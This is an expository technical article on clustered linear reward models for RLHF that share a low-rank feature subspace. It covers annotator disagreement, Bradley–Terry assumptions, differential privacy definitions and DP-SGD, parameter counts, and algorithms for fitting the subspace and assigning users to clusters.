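# Clustered reward models with a shared low-rank structure, and their estimation under privacy limits

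## Preference comparisons, linear reward models and differential privacy

Developers tune language models by having people read a prompt and two candidate responses and pick the better one. They fit a reward model, a function that scores a response to a prompt, to many thousands of these choices, and then train the language model towards responses with high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it usually uses one reward model for everybody. Clustered reward models give each group of like-minded people its own scoring function. To reduce the number of unknowns, all groups share a small set of feature directions (the "low-rank structure"), so data from other groups helps estimate the scoring function of a group with few comparisons. The comparisons are often personal, so some of these models come with a guarantee of differential privacy, a mathematical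 limit on how much one person's data can change what the developer releases.

### Two annotators and one score

Annotators can disagree about which of two responses is better without either being mistaken. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates disagreement over length with an example from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs with four annotators per pair. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response works through a numbered list of considerations in 356 words, while the other takes 53 words and leaves the matter to personal taste. Which one an annotator picks depends on whether they prefer detail or brevity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found diverging preferences on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and on 24% of the pairs in a second dataset, HelpSteer2, after excluding pairs on which nobody had more than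 a slight preference. When they read samples of the divided pairs by hand, length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2.

Annotators sometimes split evenly on a comparison. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Mansoor, 2023) reproduces two pairs of summaries from an older dataset. The 22 annotators split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a question about a road trip, but voted 22 to 0 when the summaries were of a message about dating a married man. Since they were unanimous on the second pair, they were probably not just clicking at random on the first.

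A single reward model gives the long necklace answer one score and the short answer another, regardless of who is reading. It cannot favour the long answer for one reader and the short answer for the other, so fitting it to both choices produces a gap between the scores that is a compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the choice but is not an input to the reward model. They show that with unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and no restriction on the form of the reward, the fitted model ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. If each person always picks the response they like better, Borda count reflects how many people prefer a response but not how much it matters to them.

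Their hypothetical case is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit of utility when the chatbot leaves the grant out and 20% lose 10 units. Average utility is then 1.2 units higher when the chatbot includes the grant (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but the fitted reward is higher for leaving it out, because 80% of users would choose that.

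Real reward models may not even average people's preferences faithfully. If they did, they would give two responses similar scores when people are split over which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets and found that the score gaps were about as wide on divided pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when they trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a large off-the-shelf reward model, gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 0.84 on pairs with high agreement and 0.76 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

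### Linear reward models

To score responses one needs a numerical description of them. The usual source is a pretrained language model: remove its last layer, feed in the prompt $s$ and the response $a$, and read off a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ numbers, the features. A linear reward model multiplies the features with a vector of reward weights $\theta$:

$$R_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a).$$

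*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) and *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) both set the problem up this way, with known, fixed features. Zhu and colleagues point out that the reward model behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained with RLHF, could keep adjusting the features during reward training, whereas a linear model adjusts only the last layer. This simplification leaves just $d$ unknowns and a problem whose theory statisticians understand well.

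For two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, the difference vector is $x = \phi(s,a) - \phi(s,b)$. The Bradley–Terry model turns it into the probability that a person picks $a$ over $b$:

$$P(a \succ b \mid s) = \sigma\big(R_\theta(s,a) - R_\theta(s,b)\big) = \sigma(\theta^\top x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

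Zermelo introduced the formula in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). It is classically used to rank players or teams from match results, which requires many matches per player. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast two uses with language models. A public leaderboard ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, each response is typically compared with only one other response, once. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for every response, and separate scores would not cover responses outside the data. Scoring responses by their features solves both problems, because all responses share the same $d$ weights. Springall added features to the model in 1973.

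The fitting itself is textbook material. Write $y_i = 1$ if the annotator in comparison $i$ picked the first response and $y_i = 0$ otherwise. The maximum-likelihood weights minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ y_i \log \sigma(\theta^\top x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top x_i)\big) \Big],$$

which is the loss of ordinary logistic regression with the difference vectors as inputs and no intercept. (An intercept would reward a response for coming first on the screen. Without one, swapping the two responses turns $x$ into $-x$ and $y$ into $1-y$ and leaves the loss as it was.)

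An example with two features, detail and warmth, illustrates this. Suppose the long necklace answer has features (0.9, 0.2) and the short one has (0.1, 0.6), so the difference vector, long minus short, is (0.8, −0.4). A reader with weights (2, 1) likes both detail and warmth. For this reader, the long answer scores 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.0 and the short one scores 0.8. The gap is 1.2, so the reader picks the long answer with probability 0.77. A reader with weights (−2, 1) likes warmth just as much but dislikes detail. For this reader, the gap is −1.6 − 0.4 = −2.0, and the probability of picking the long answer is 0.12.

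If we fit one set of weights to both readers, starting from (0, 0), the model initially gives either answer a probability of 0.5. Each comparison moves the weights in the direction $(y - \sigma(\theta^\top x))\,x$. The first reader's vote for the long answer contributes 0.5 × (0.8, −0.4) = (0.4, −0.2), and the second reader's vote for the short answer contributes (−0.4, 0.2). These cancel, so the weights stay at zero, which describes a person who cares about neither detail nor warmth. With endless repetitions of the comparison, half from each reader, the fitted probability of choosing the long answer would settle at the average of the readers' two probabilities, about 0.44. This corresponds to a reward gap of −0.23, while the true gaps are 1.2 and −2.0. Pooled comparisons between equally detailed answers would still reveal the weight on warmth, which is the same for both readers.

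### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

Sun and colleagues state the assumptions about annotators behind the formula. Every response has one fixed utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, independently across comparisons. If the difference followed a normal distribution instead, the result would be Thurstone's model. The annotator who prefers short answers violates the independence assumption, because a bias against long answers points the same way every time. The pooled fit treats this persistent taste as independent noise.

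The formula also forces the responses into a ranking. If $a$ beats $b$ at least half the time and $b$ beats $c$ at least half the time, then $a$ must beat $c$ at least as often as the larger of those two rates, a property called strong stochastic transitivity. The Bradley–Terry model is severely restricted, with only nine free parameters to reproduce the 45 pairwise probabilities among ten responses, by Fang and colleagues' parameter count.

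A population can violate the property even when no group within it has cyclic preferences. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, construct a case with three groups and three responses. The first group always prefers response 2 to response 1, the second always prefers 1 to 3, the third always prefers 3 to 2, and each group is indifferent about the remaining pairs. If the groups are of equal size, then in the population 2 beats 1, 1 beats 3 and 3 beats 2, each with probability 2/3, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The fitted reward ranks response 1 highest if the first group is made slightly smaller, and response 2 highest if it is made slightly larger. A language model trained only to maximise the reward would therefore switch from always giving one response to always giving the other. Munos and colleagues conclude that one should model pairwise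 preferences directly, without a reward. A milder remedy is to fit a separate reward for each group. The population then no longer needs a single ranking, but the formula and all its requirements still apply within each group.

Finally, comparisons determine only differences in reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that rewards of 2.0 and 0.8 predict the same choices as rewards of 102.0 and 100.8, even when the rewards are built from features. In a linear model, any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels from the difference vector, so more comparisons cannot reveal its weight. Nor can they determine the weights along any direction in which the difference vectors have no component. With the necklace comparison alone, adding any multiple of (1, 2) to the weights would leave the gap unchanged, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0. Zhu and colleagues get a unique answer partly by requiring the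 weights to sum to zero and capping their length. In clustered models, the limit also means that the raw scores of two clusters have no common zero, so a response that scores 3 in one cluster and 1 in another need not be more popular in the first.

### Why comparisons are sensitive

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give an example of a sensitive prompt. The writer is a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area, diagnosed two years ago with early-onset Parkinson's disease, who names a current drug and asks about switching to another. The writer gives no name, but their age, job, location and illness together may be enough to identify them.

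An annotator's choice between two responses can also be revealing. One MultiPref prompt asks why Latinos are privileged. One response says that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other rejects the premise outright. Choosing between them reveals something about the annotator's politics. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) treats both prompts and judgments as private, because prompts can expose health or identity and judgments can expose beliefs and habits.

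Removing names is not enough to protect privacy, because training can leave traces of individual records in a model. Attackers can extract text or infer whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference). Weights fitted to a cluster of five people come close to describing those five people.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces an output, and it requires the procedure to use randomness. An algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

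$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Neighbouring datasets differ in one record, which here is one comparison. Smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger protection. Suppose a fitted weight has a 10% probability of being positive when a certain comparison is absent from the data. With $\delta = 0$, adding that comparison can raise the probability to at most 11.1% if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 27.2% if $\varepsilon = 1$ and 95.5% if $\varepsilon = 3$. At $\varepsilon = 3$, the sign of the weight could therefore tell an observer a great deal about whether the comparison is in the data.

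The second parameter, $\delta$, allows for a small probability of failure. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) recommend setting $\delta$ below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records. At $\delta = 1/n$, an algorithm that prints one randomly chosen record in full satisfies the definition even when $\varepsilon = 0$, if neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record.

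The strength of a privacy guarantee depends on which datasets count as neighbours. Abadi and colleagues use the term for datasets that differ by the addition of one record, whereas Cho and Sun use it for datasets that differ in the contents of one record. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ under the first definition may imply only $2\varepsilon$ under the second (with $\delta = 0$). NIST, the US standards institute, gives official guidance on judging such claims in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), by Near, Darais and colleagues.

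*A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) lists composition and post-processing among the core properties of differential privacy. Both help make the definition workable for algorithms with many steps.

Under composition, the privacy losses from separate analyses of the same data add up. If a developer releases the average length of the chosen responses with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and then fits reward weights to the same comparisons with $\varepsilon = 1$, the total $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, and the $\delta$s add as well. The privacy budget is the maximum total allowed across all the steps.

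**Parallel composition** applies when the steps read disjoint data, and the total privacy loss is then the largest of the steps' losses instead of their sum. If the comparisons are split by hospital and one reward model is fitted per hospital with $\varepsilon = 1$, the collection of models also satisfies $\varepsilon = 1$, because adding or removing one comparison affects only one model. Gao and Yang apply this rule to clusters of comparisons. If the clusters come from private data, the clustering has to be private too, and its privacy loss is added to that of the models. If neighbouring datasets differ by a replacement, the new record may belong to a different hospital from the old one, so two models can change and the rule can guarantee only $\varepsilon = 2$. Miranda-Pascual, Parra-Arnau and Strufe (2023) warn in general terms that the original theorem does not translate well to every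 definition of neighbouring datasets.

**Post-processing.** Further processing of a private output cannot weaken the guarantee, provided it doesn't use the data again. Cho and Sun rely on this when they fit the reward model privately and then use it to re-rank the responses of an existing language model, with no further privacy loss. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a kind of training that post-processing doesn't cover. Rewards come from verified reference answers, so there is no reward model to protect, and the language model reads the private prompts again at every step. The guarantee therefore has to cover the updates of the language model itself.

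### Whom the guarantee covers, and against whom

In the central version of differential privacy, a trusted party holds the raw data and adds noise to what it releases. For example, a company might store its users' comparisons and publish noisy reward weights. In the local version, only the user sees their own raw data. Each user's phone might flip the reported choice with a known probability before sending it (randomised response). The local version gives stronger protection but adds more noise. Chowdhury and colleagues note that a local guarantee implies a central one by post-processing, because all later computation uses data that are already private.

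Their own work concerns label privacy, under which neighbouring datasets differ only in which response one annotator preferred. They justify this restriction by arguing that laboratories usually take prompts from an existing public collection, so only the annotator's choice is personal. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) uses the local form of the same definition, in which the learner sees the choices only after they have been randomised. The restriction seems right for paid annotators who work through public prompts. It does not protect the Parkinson's patient, whose secret is in the prompt, and comparisons that a company gathers from users of a live product are more like the patient's case. Cho and Sun therefore protect the entire record, including the prompt, both responses and the choice.

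One person may also contribute many records. Record-level privacy protects a single comparison, and Abadi and colleagues mention that the guarantee degrades gradually for groups of records from the same individual. But for someone with $m = 50$ comparisons in the data, a record-level $\varepsilon$ of 1 guarantees only $\varepsilon = 50$ for everything they contributed, and a factor of $e^{50}$ is too large to give meaningful protection. User-level privacy treats two datasets as neighbours if they differ in all of one person's records, so the stated $\varepsilon$ applies to the person. It requires more noise because the algorithm has to hide a larger change. In an early demonstration, McMahan and co-authors obtained user-level guarantees in federated learning (training on data that stay on users' devices) with an acceptable loss of accuracy, according to *Improving Deep Learning with Differential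 Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020).

### Gradient descent with noise

The most common way to fit a model under such a guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), in the form Abadi and colleagues gave it. At each step the algorithm draws a random sample of about $L$ records and computes the gradient of the loss for each record separately. It clips every gradient longer than a threshold $C$ down to length $C$; with $C = 0.25$, the necklace comparison's push of (0.4, −0.2), which has length 0.45, shrinks to (0.22, −0.11). It then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{noise}} C$ to each coordinate, divides by $L$ and takes a step. Clipping limits each record's effect on the sum, and the noise masks that limited effect. A "privacy accountant" tracks the total privacy loss over all steps, and a tighter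 analysis can prove a much stronger guarantee for the same training run. For 10,000 steps that each sample 1% of the data, with $\sigma_{\text{noise}} = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, Abadi and colleagues obtained $\varepsilon \approx 1.26$, where the best earlier theorem gave 9.34. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that DP-SGD often reduces performance significantly and is very sensitive to the clipping threshold and noise level. The noise in the averaged gradient has standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{noise}} C / L$, so with the other settings equal, a reward model takes noisier steps if its cluster has few comparisons and it can draw only small samples.

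## Reward weights that differ by cluster and share a subspace

A separate linear reward model for each of $K$ clusters requires $K$ weight vectors $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$ with $d$ entries each. Gao and Yang start from sentence embeddings with 1,024 entries. With that many features, a cluster of users who made a total of 200 comparisons would have about five unknowns per comparison. Models with a shared subspace assume that tastes differ along only a few directions of the feature space, which cuts the unknowns per cluster to a handful. Most of these models cluster users, but Gao and Yang cluster individual comparisons.

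### The model

Each cluster's reward weights are a product $\theta_k = B w_k$. The matrix $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and is the same for everyone, while $w_k$ has $r$ entries and belongs to cluster $k$. The reward is then

$$R_k(s,a) = \theta_k^\top \phi(s,a) = w_k^\top \big(B^\top \phi(s,a)\big).$$

The product $B^\top\phi$ reduces the $d$ features of a response to $r$ scores, and $w_k$ contains cluster $k$'s weights on those scores. Multiplying by $B^\top$ reduces a difference vector $x$ in the same way, so a member of cluster $k$ picks the first response with probability $\sigma(w_k^\top B^\top x)$.

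*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) uses this form for groups whose membership the developer already knows. One shared linear layer follows the frozen language model, and each group has a single output neuron on top of that layer. The entries of $w_k$ must be non-negative and sum to one. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) first gives each user their own $w$ and then clusters the users. It also allows the condensing step to be nonlinear. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses the equation above, with one weight vector per user.

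The necklace answers can serve as an example with $d = 4$ and $r = 2$. Let the features be word count, number of considerations listed, friendly phrases and direct address to the reader, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The long answer has features (1.0, 0.8, 0.1, 0.3) and the short one (0.2, 0.0, 0.5, 0.7). The first column of $B$ averages the first two features into "detail", and the second column averages the last two into "warmth". This gives the long answer (0.9, 0.2) and the short one (0.1, 0.6), as before. In the table, clusters 1 and 2 have the weights of the two earlier readers, and cluster 3 is new:

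| Cluster | $w_k$ (detail, warmth) | $\theta_k$ on the four features | Reward gap, long minus short | Probability of picking the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | (−1, −1, 0.5, 0.5) | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | (0, 0, 1.5, 1.5) | −1.2 | 0.23 |

Put the clusters' weights side by side and they form a $d \times K$ matrix

$$\Theta = [\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K] = B\,[w_1, \dots, w_K] = BW.$$

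Every column of $\Theta$ is a linear combination of the $r$ columns of $B$, so $\Theta$ has rank at most $r$. In the example, $\Theta$ is a 4 × 3 matrix of rank 2, and its third column is 1.5 times the sum of the other two. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies the same argument to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a product of two thin matrices to its weights. If all users share the left-hand factor, the matrix formed by placing their updates side by side has rank at most the number of columns in that factor.

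The restriction rules out some tastes. Every weight vector in the example has equal first and second entries, so no cluster can like long answers and dislike lists of considerations. People with that taste would have weights such as (1, −1, 0, 0), which are perpendicular to both columns of $B$, so the closest weights in the subspace are all zeros. When developers fit $B$ to everyone's comparisons, a small group has little influence on which directions it contains, so small groups with an unusual taste seem most likely to lose out. An older, softer version of the model, which *A Survey on Multi-Task Learning* (2017) attributes to Ando and Zhang, sets $\theta_k = u_k + B w_k$, where $u_k$ is a deviation with all $d$ entries, and penalises the squared size of the $u_k$. As the penalty grows, every $u_k$ shrinks to zero and the model reduces to the strict one.

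### What the comparisons can determine

$B$ and $w_k$ are not unique. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $A$, the pair $BA$ and $A^{-1}w_k$ gives the same $\theta_k$ and so the same predictions. In the example, replacing the columns "detail" and "warmth" with their sum and difference would change cluster 1's weights from (2, 1) to (1.5, 0.5) without changing any score. So the statement that cluster 1 cares twice as much about detail as about warmth depends on a choice of axes that the comparisons do not determine.

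This matters for interpretation because Mukherjee and colleagues suggest reading the columns of $B$ as human traits. Their sum-to-one rule narrows the choice of columns by placing every group's weights inside the shape whose corners are the columns. But with three columns that shape is a triangle, and many triangles can enclose the same few points. The rule also means that a dislike of detail needs its own column, pointing towards brevity. Park and colleagues assume only that two representations with nearly the same rewards differ by a rotation or reflection. They can prove this when the condensing step is linear with orthonormal directions and the features are not degenerate.

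Comparisons can reveal the subspace itself, provided the weights of different people reach every direction in it. Suppose the only two clusters had weights (2, 1) and (4, 2). Both lie on one line, so the second column of $B$ could be anything. The diversity condition excludes such cases. Park and colleagues require the $r$-th largest squared singular value of the $r \times N$ matrix of all users' weights to be at least a constant times $N/r$. Squared singular values measure how far the columns of a matrix extend, in total, along each of its main directions. If every user's weight vector has length 1, the $r$ values add up to $N$, and an even spread would give $N/r$ to each. The condition therefore requires the direction with the smallest value to get at least a fixed fraction of an even share. A population with fewer than $r$ distinct weight vectors cannot meet it.

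### Counting the unknowns

Separate models have $Kd$ free parameters. In the shared model $B$ has $dr$ entries and $W$ has $rK$, but $r^2$ of these only fix the choice of $A$, which leaves

$$dr + rK - r^2 = r(d + K - r).$$

*Computing the degrees of freedom of rank-regularized estimators and cousins* (2019) gives the same formula for any matrix of fixed rank. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) derives it for square matrices by counting the parameters of the singular value decomposition.

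With $d = 1024$, $K = 50$ and $r = 8$, separate models have 51,200 free parameters and the shared model has 8,528. Nearly all of the 8,528 describe the subspace, which every comparison in the data helps to estimate. A 51st cluster would add 8 unknowns instead of 1,024. The difference is larger when each user has a separate reward model. For $N$ users, Park and colleagues compare $dr + Nr$ parameters with $Nd$, which for 1,000 users comes to 16,192 against 1,024,000. Error bounds are needed to determine how much this improves accuracy.

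The parameter count somewhat understates the shared model's flexibility. *Computing the degrees of freedom* studies the best low-rank approximation to a noisy matrix and measures how closely the fit follows the noise. These degrees of freedom typically exceed the number of free parameters, because the procedure also picks its directions from the noisy data. The excess is large when the weakest direction kept is barely stronger than the strongest one dropped. Reward models are fitted to comparisons instead of a noisy copy of $\Theta$, so the formula does not carry over exactly, but one would still expect a large excess if tastes had no clear cut-off after $r$ directions.

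### When sharing is no restriction

The saving from sharing factorises neatly:

$$Kd - r(d + K - r) = (d - r)(K - r).$$

It shrinks to zero as $K$ falls to $r$, and below that point the rank limit has no effect. Five weight vectors always lie in some five-dimensional subspace, so with $K = 5$ and $r = 20$, any five vectors satisfy the requirement that $\Theta$ have rank at most 20. A developer who fitted $B$ and $W$ jointly by maximum likelihood, with no penalty, would get the same five reward models as from five separate fits, and the small clusters would have gained nothing from the other clusters' data. *Federated Multi-Task Learning under a Mixture of Distributions* (2021) includes this limit when it defines the shared space in Ando and Zhang's method, whose dimension is at most the smaller of $d$ and the number of tasks.

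Gao and Yang nevertheless use $K = 5$ clusters and 20 dimensions. Before forming any clusters, they apply a private form of principal component analysis (PCA) to the difference vectors of all comparisons, reducing them from 1,024 to 20 dimensions. PCA finds the directions along which the difference vectors vary most. The reduction helps because each cluster then has only 20 weights to fit, so the five clusters have 100 unknowns in total instead of 5,120.

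This projection restricts the reward weights to a 20-dimensional subspace that the developer has already fixed, though the five weight vectors can still have any rank up to five. Fixing the subspace first is essential because specifying a 20-dimensional subspace of a 1,024-dimensional space takes $20 \times (1024 - 20) = 20{,}080$ numbers, about four times as many as the five separate models contain. Learning it from people's choices would therefore save no parameters. PCA instead finds the subspace from the spread of the difference vectors, which provides plenty of information and doesn't depend on how well any reward model predicts choices. However, PCA may discard a direction that people care about but along which responses differ little, and then no cluster can recover it. In Gao and Yang's experiments, the language model at the end of the pipeline did worse without the projection, and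 10 or 30 dimensions worked about as well as 20. These runs were private, so part of the benefit probably came from adding noise to 20 coordinates instead of 1,024.

"Shared low-rank structure" can thus refer to two different things:

- **A low-rank matrix of reward weights.** The subspace is whatever best explains the choices of all clusters together. The assumption has content only if $r < K$.
- **A common low-dimensional projection of the features.** The subspace comes from the difference vectors before anyone fits reward weights. It restricts every cluster, even if there is only one.

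Gao and Yang's own phrase, "shared linear structure", describes a weaker condition than either. It means that users share the features $\phi$ but weight them differently, which is true of any set of linear reward models on common features.

The distinction matters less once the subspace is known. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) first estimates a low-rank parameter matrix by maximum likelihood and then projects the problem into the estimated subspace, so the first kind of structure supplies a projection of the second kind. Any error in the estimated subspace carries over to the second step. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) points out that finding one user's weights is a plain logistic regression once the shared features are fixed, and this holds however the features were obtained.

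### What clusters add, and what they assume

Clustering produces low rank. If $N$ users have only $K$ distinct weight vectors, the $d \times N$ matrix of all users' weights has rank at most $K$. *Convex Multitask Learning with Flexible Task Clusters* (2012) reports a proof that clustered multi-task learning is equivalent to Ando and Zhang's method. Low rank does not imply strict clusters, though, because a thousand users' weight vectors can be scattered evenly over a plane, which gives rank 2 and no clusters. *LoRe* (2025), for example, uses a shared subspace without clusters by giving each user their own weights on a shared set of reward functions.

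Clusters help because many users make very few comparisons. If a user makes five comparisons in a subspace with $r = 8$, and the five condensed difference vectors are linearly independent, then some weights fit the user's choices perfectly, whatever those choices are, and the likelihood keeps rising as those weights grow without limit. Park and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector, and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* adds a penalty on its squared length. Either method yields an estimate, but with so little data the estimate depends heavily on the cap or the penalty. Forty such users in one cluster supply 200 comparisons for the same eight weights. Park and colleagues recommend clusters for this situation, and also because a developer can fine-tune one language model per cluster but hardly one per person.

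The model assumes that everyone in a cluster has the same weights. Park and colleagues measure how far users depart from this assumption with a "label discrepancy". This is the largest difference, over all reward functions in the class, between the average log-likelihood of a user's choices and that of the whole cluster's choices. Using more clusters reduces this bias but leaves less data for each cluster, which increases the variance of the estimates.

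Suppose a user in the necklace example has weights (1, 2), halfway between cluster 1 at (2, 1) and cluster 3 at (0, 3). The reward gap is then zero, so this user has no preference between the two answers. Cluster 1 predicts the long answer with probability 0.77 and cluster 3 with probability 0.23, so either assignment is off by 0.27. The assignment is also close to arbitrary, because a single vote for the long answer is more than three times as likely under cluster 1 as under cluster 3, and a vote for the short answer favors cluster 3 just as strongly. Many other comparisons barely help with the assignment. If two answers are equally detailed and one is warmer by 0.5, this user picks the warmer one with probability 0.73, while the clusters predict 0.62 and 0.82.

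Such users also make the fit worse for the people who do belong to the cluster. If they make up a quarter of cluster 1, the share of its members' votes for the long answer falls from 77% to 70%. With unlimited data on this one comparison, the fitted reward gap drops from 1.2 to about 0.85. A fourth cluster at (1, 2) would solve the problem if there were enough similar users to estimate it. Otherwise, the user needs either individual weights, which are only two numbers in a two-dimensional subspace, or a model that treats users as weighted mixtures of clusters, here half cluster 1 and half cluster 3.

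In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) split 21 annotators of Reddit summaries into two groups, based on a vector of 16 numbers that their model had learned for each annotator. A single reward model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and the two group models did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time. The authors conclude that clustering helps, but this seems premature because they give no margins of error and all three models are close to the 50% of random guessing. The groups may not be real either. The highest cosine similarity they list between two annotators' vectors is 0.45, and if the 21 vectors pointed in random directions, we would expect about seven of the 210 pairs to be at least that similar.

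## Fitting the subspace and assigning users to clusters

To estimate the shared model, a developer has to find the matrix $B$, each cluster's weights and each user's cluster, all from the same choices. Park and colleagues first fit $B$ together with a separate weight vector for every user. They then keep $B$, discard the individual weights and sort the users into $K$ clusters.

### Fitting everyone's weights together

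Let $x_{ij}$ be user $i$'s $j$-th difference vector, taken as the picked response minus the rejected one, so that the model gives the user's choice probability $\sigma(w_i^\top B^\top x_{ij})$. Algorithm 1 of Park and colleagues maximises the log-likelihood of all choices at once:

$$(\hat B, \hat w_1, \dots, \hat w_N) = \arg\max_{B,\ \|w_i\| \le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \sigma\big(w_i^\top B^\top x_{ij}\big).$$

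The cap $c$ again keeps the weights finite. All users' comparisons help determine $B$, but given $B$, $w_i$ depends only on user $i$'s own comparisons.

The problem is easy if either $B$ or the users' weights are known. Given $B$, we can find the weights with $N$ separate logistic regressions, each with $r$ unknowns, and given the weights, we can find $B$ with a single logistic regression with $dr$ unknowns. Both problems are concave, so gradient ascent reaches the maximum. The joint problem is not concave. With one feature and one direction, $B = 1, w = 2$ and $B = -1, w = -2$ make the same predictions, but their midpoint, $B = 0, w = 0$, gives every choice a probability of 0.5. A gradient method that starts with $B$ and all the weights at zero never moves, because the gradient there is zero.

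In their tests, Park and colleagues train with AdamW, a common gradient method, for one pass through the data. Their accuracy theorems assume the exact maximum, which this training is not guaranteed to reach.

Algorithm 1 also accounts for estimation error when it picks a language model for each user. It collects all reward functions whose gaps on the users' comparisons are close to the fitted gaps, then picks the language model with the best worst-case performance over this set, relative to a reference model. Park and colleagues omit this step for clusters because they would need such a set for every possible way of clustering the users. They also omit it from their experiments.

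### Choosing K weight vectors

Algorithm 3 takes $\hat B$ as given and looks for $K$ weight vectors, under the same cap:

$$\max_{w_1,\dots,w_K}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \sigma\big(w_k^\top \hat B^\top x_{ij}\big).$$

The inner maximum assigns each user to the single cluster under which all their comparisons are jointly most likely. Park and colleagues adapt the idea from work on federated learning.

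Running an ordinary clustering method on the individual weights $\hat w_i$ from Algorithm 1 is unreliable when users have fewer comparisons than there are directions. Their weights then depend heavily on the cap, so the distance between two weight vectors is a poor measure of how much the users' preferences differ. Assigning users by likelihood avoids this problem. If none of a user's comparisons involve warmth, all values of the weight on warmth fit equally well, so warmth doesn't affect that user's assignment.

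The natural way to maximize this objective resembles k-means. It assigns each user to their most likely cluster, refits each cluster's weights by logistic regression on its members' comparisons, and repeats. Neither step can lower the objective, so the procedure converges, but possibly far from the best solution, because the objective isn't concave in the cluster weights. With two clusters, swapping $w_1$ and $w_2$ leaves the objective unchanged, but setting both to their average gives every user the same reward model, which usually fits worse.

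### The version that trains language models

Park and colleagues consider the nested maximum harder than a standard optimisation problem and offer a practical substitute, Algorithm 6. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model gives response $a$ to prompt $s$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model before training, DPO treats

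$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

as the reward and inserts it into the Bradley–Terry formula. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Draw $K$ users at random and train one language model on each user's comparisons. Assign all other users to clusters at random.
2. Draw $K$ users again. Move each of them to the language model under which their choices are likeliest, and leave everyone else in place.
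3. Train each language model for a few steps on the comparisons of the drawn users who have just joined it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds, then assign every user to their likeliest model.

The random assignments in step 1 don't affect the result, because step 3 trains only on newly reassigned users and step 4 overwrites the other users' assignments.

Algorithm 6 doesn't use $\hat B$ either. It trains $K$ language models that share only their initialization, so it replaces the clustering in Algorithm 3 but loses the shared subspace and its benefit to small clusters.

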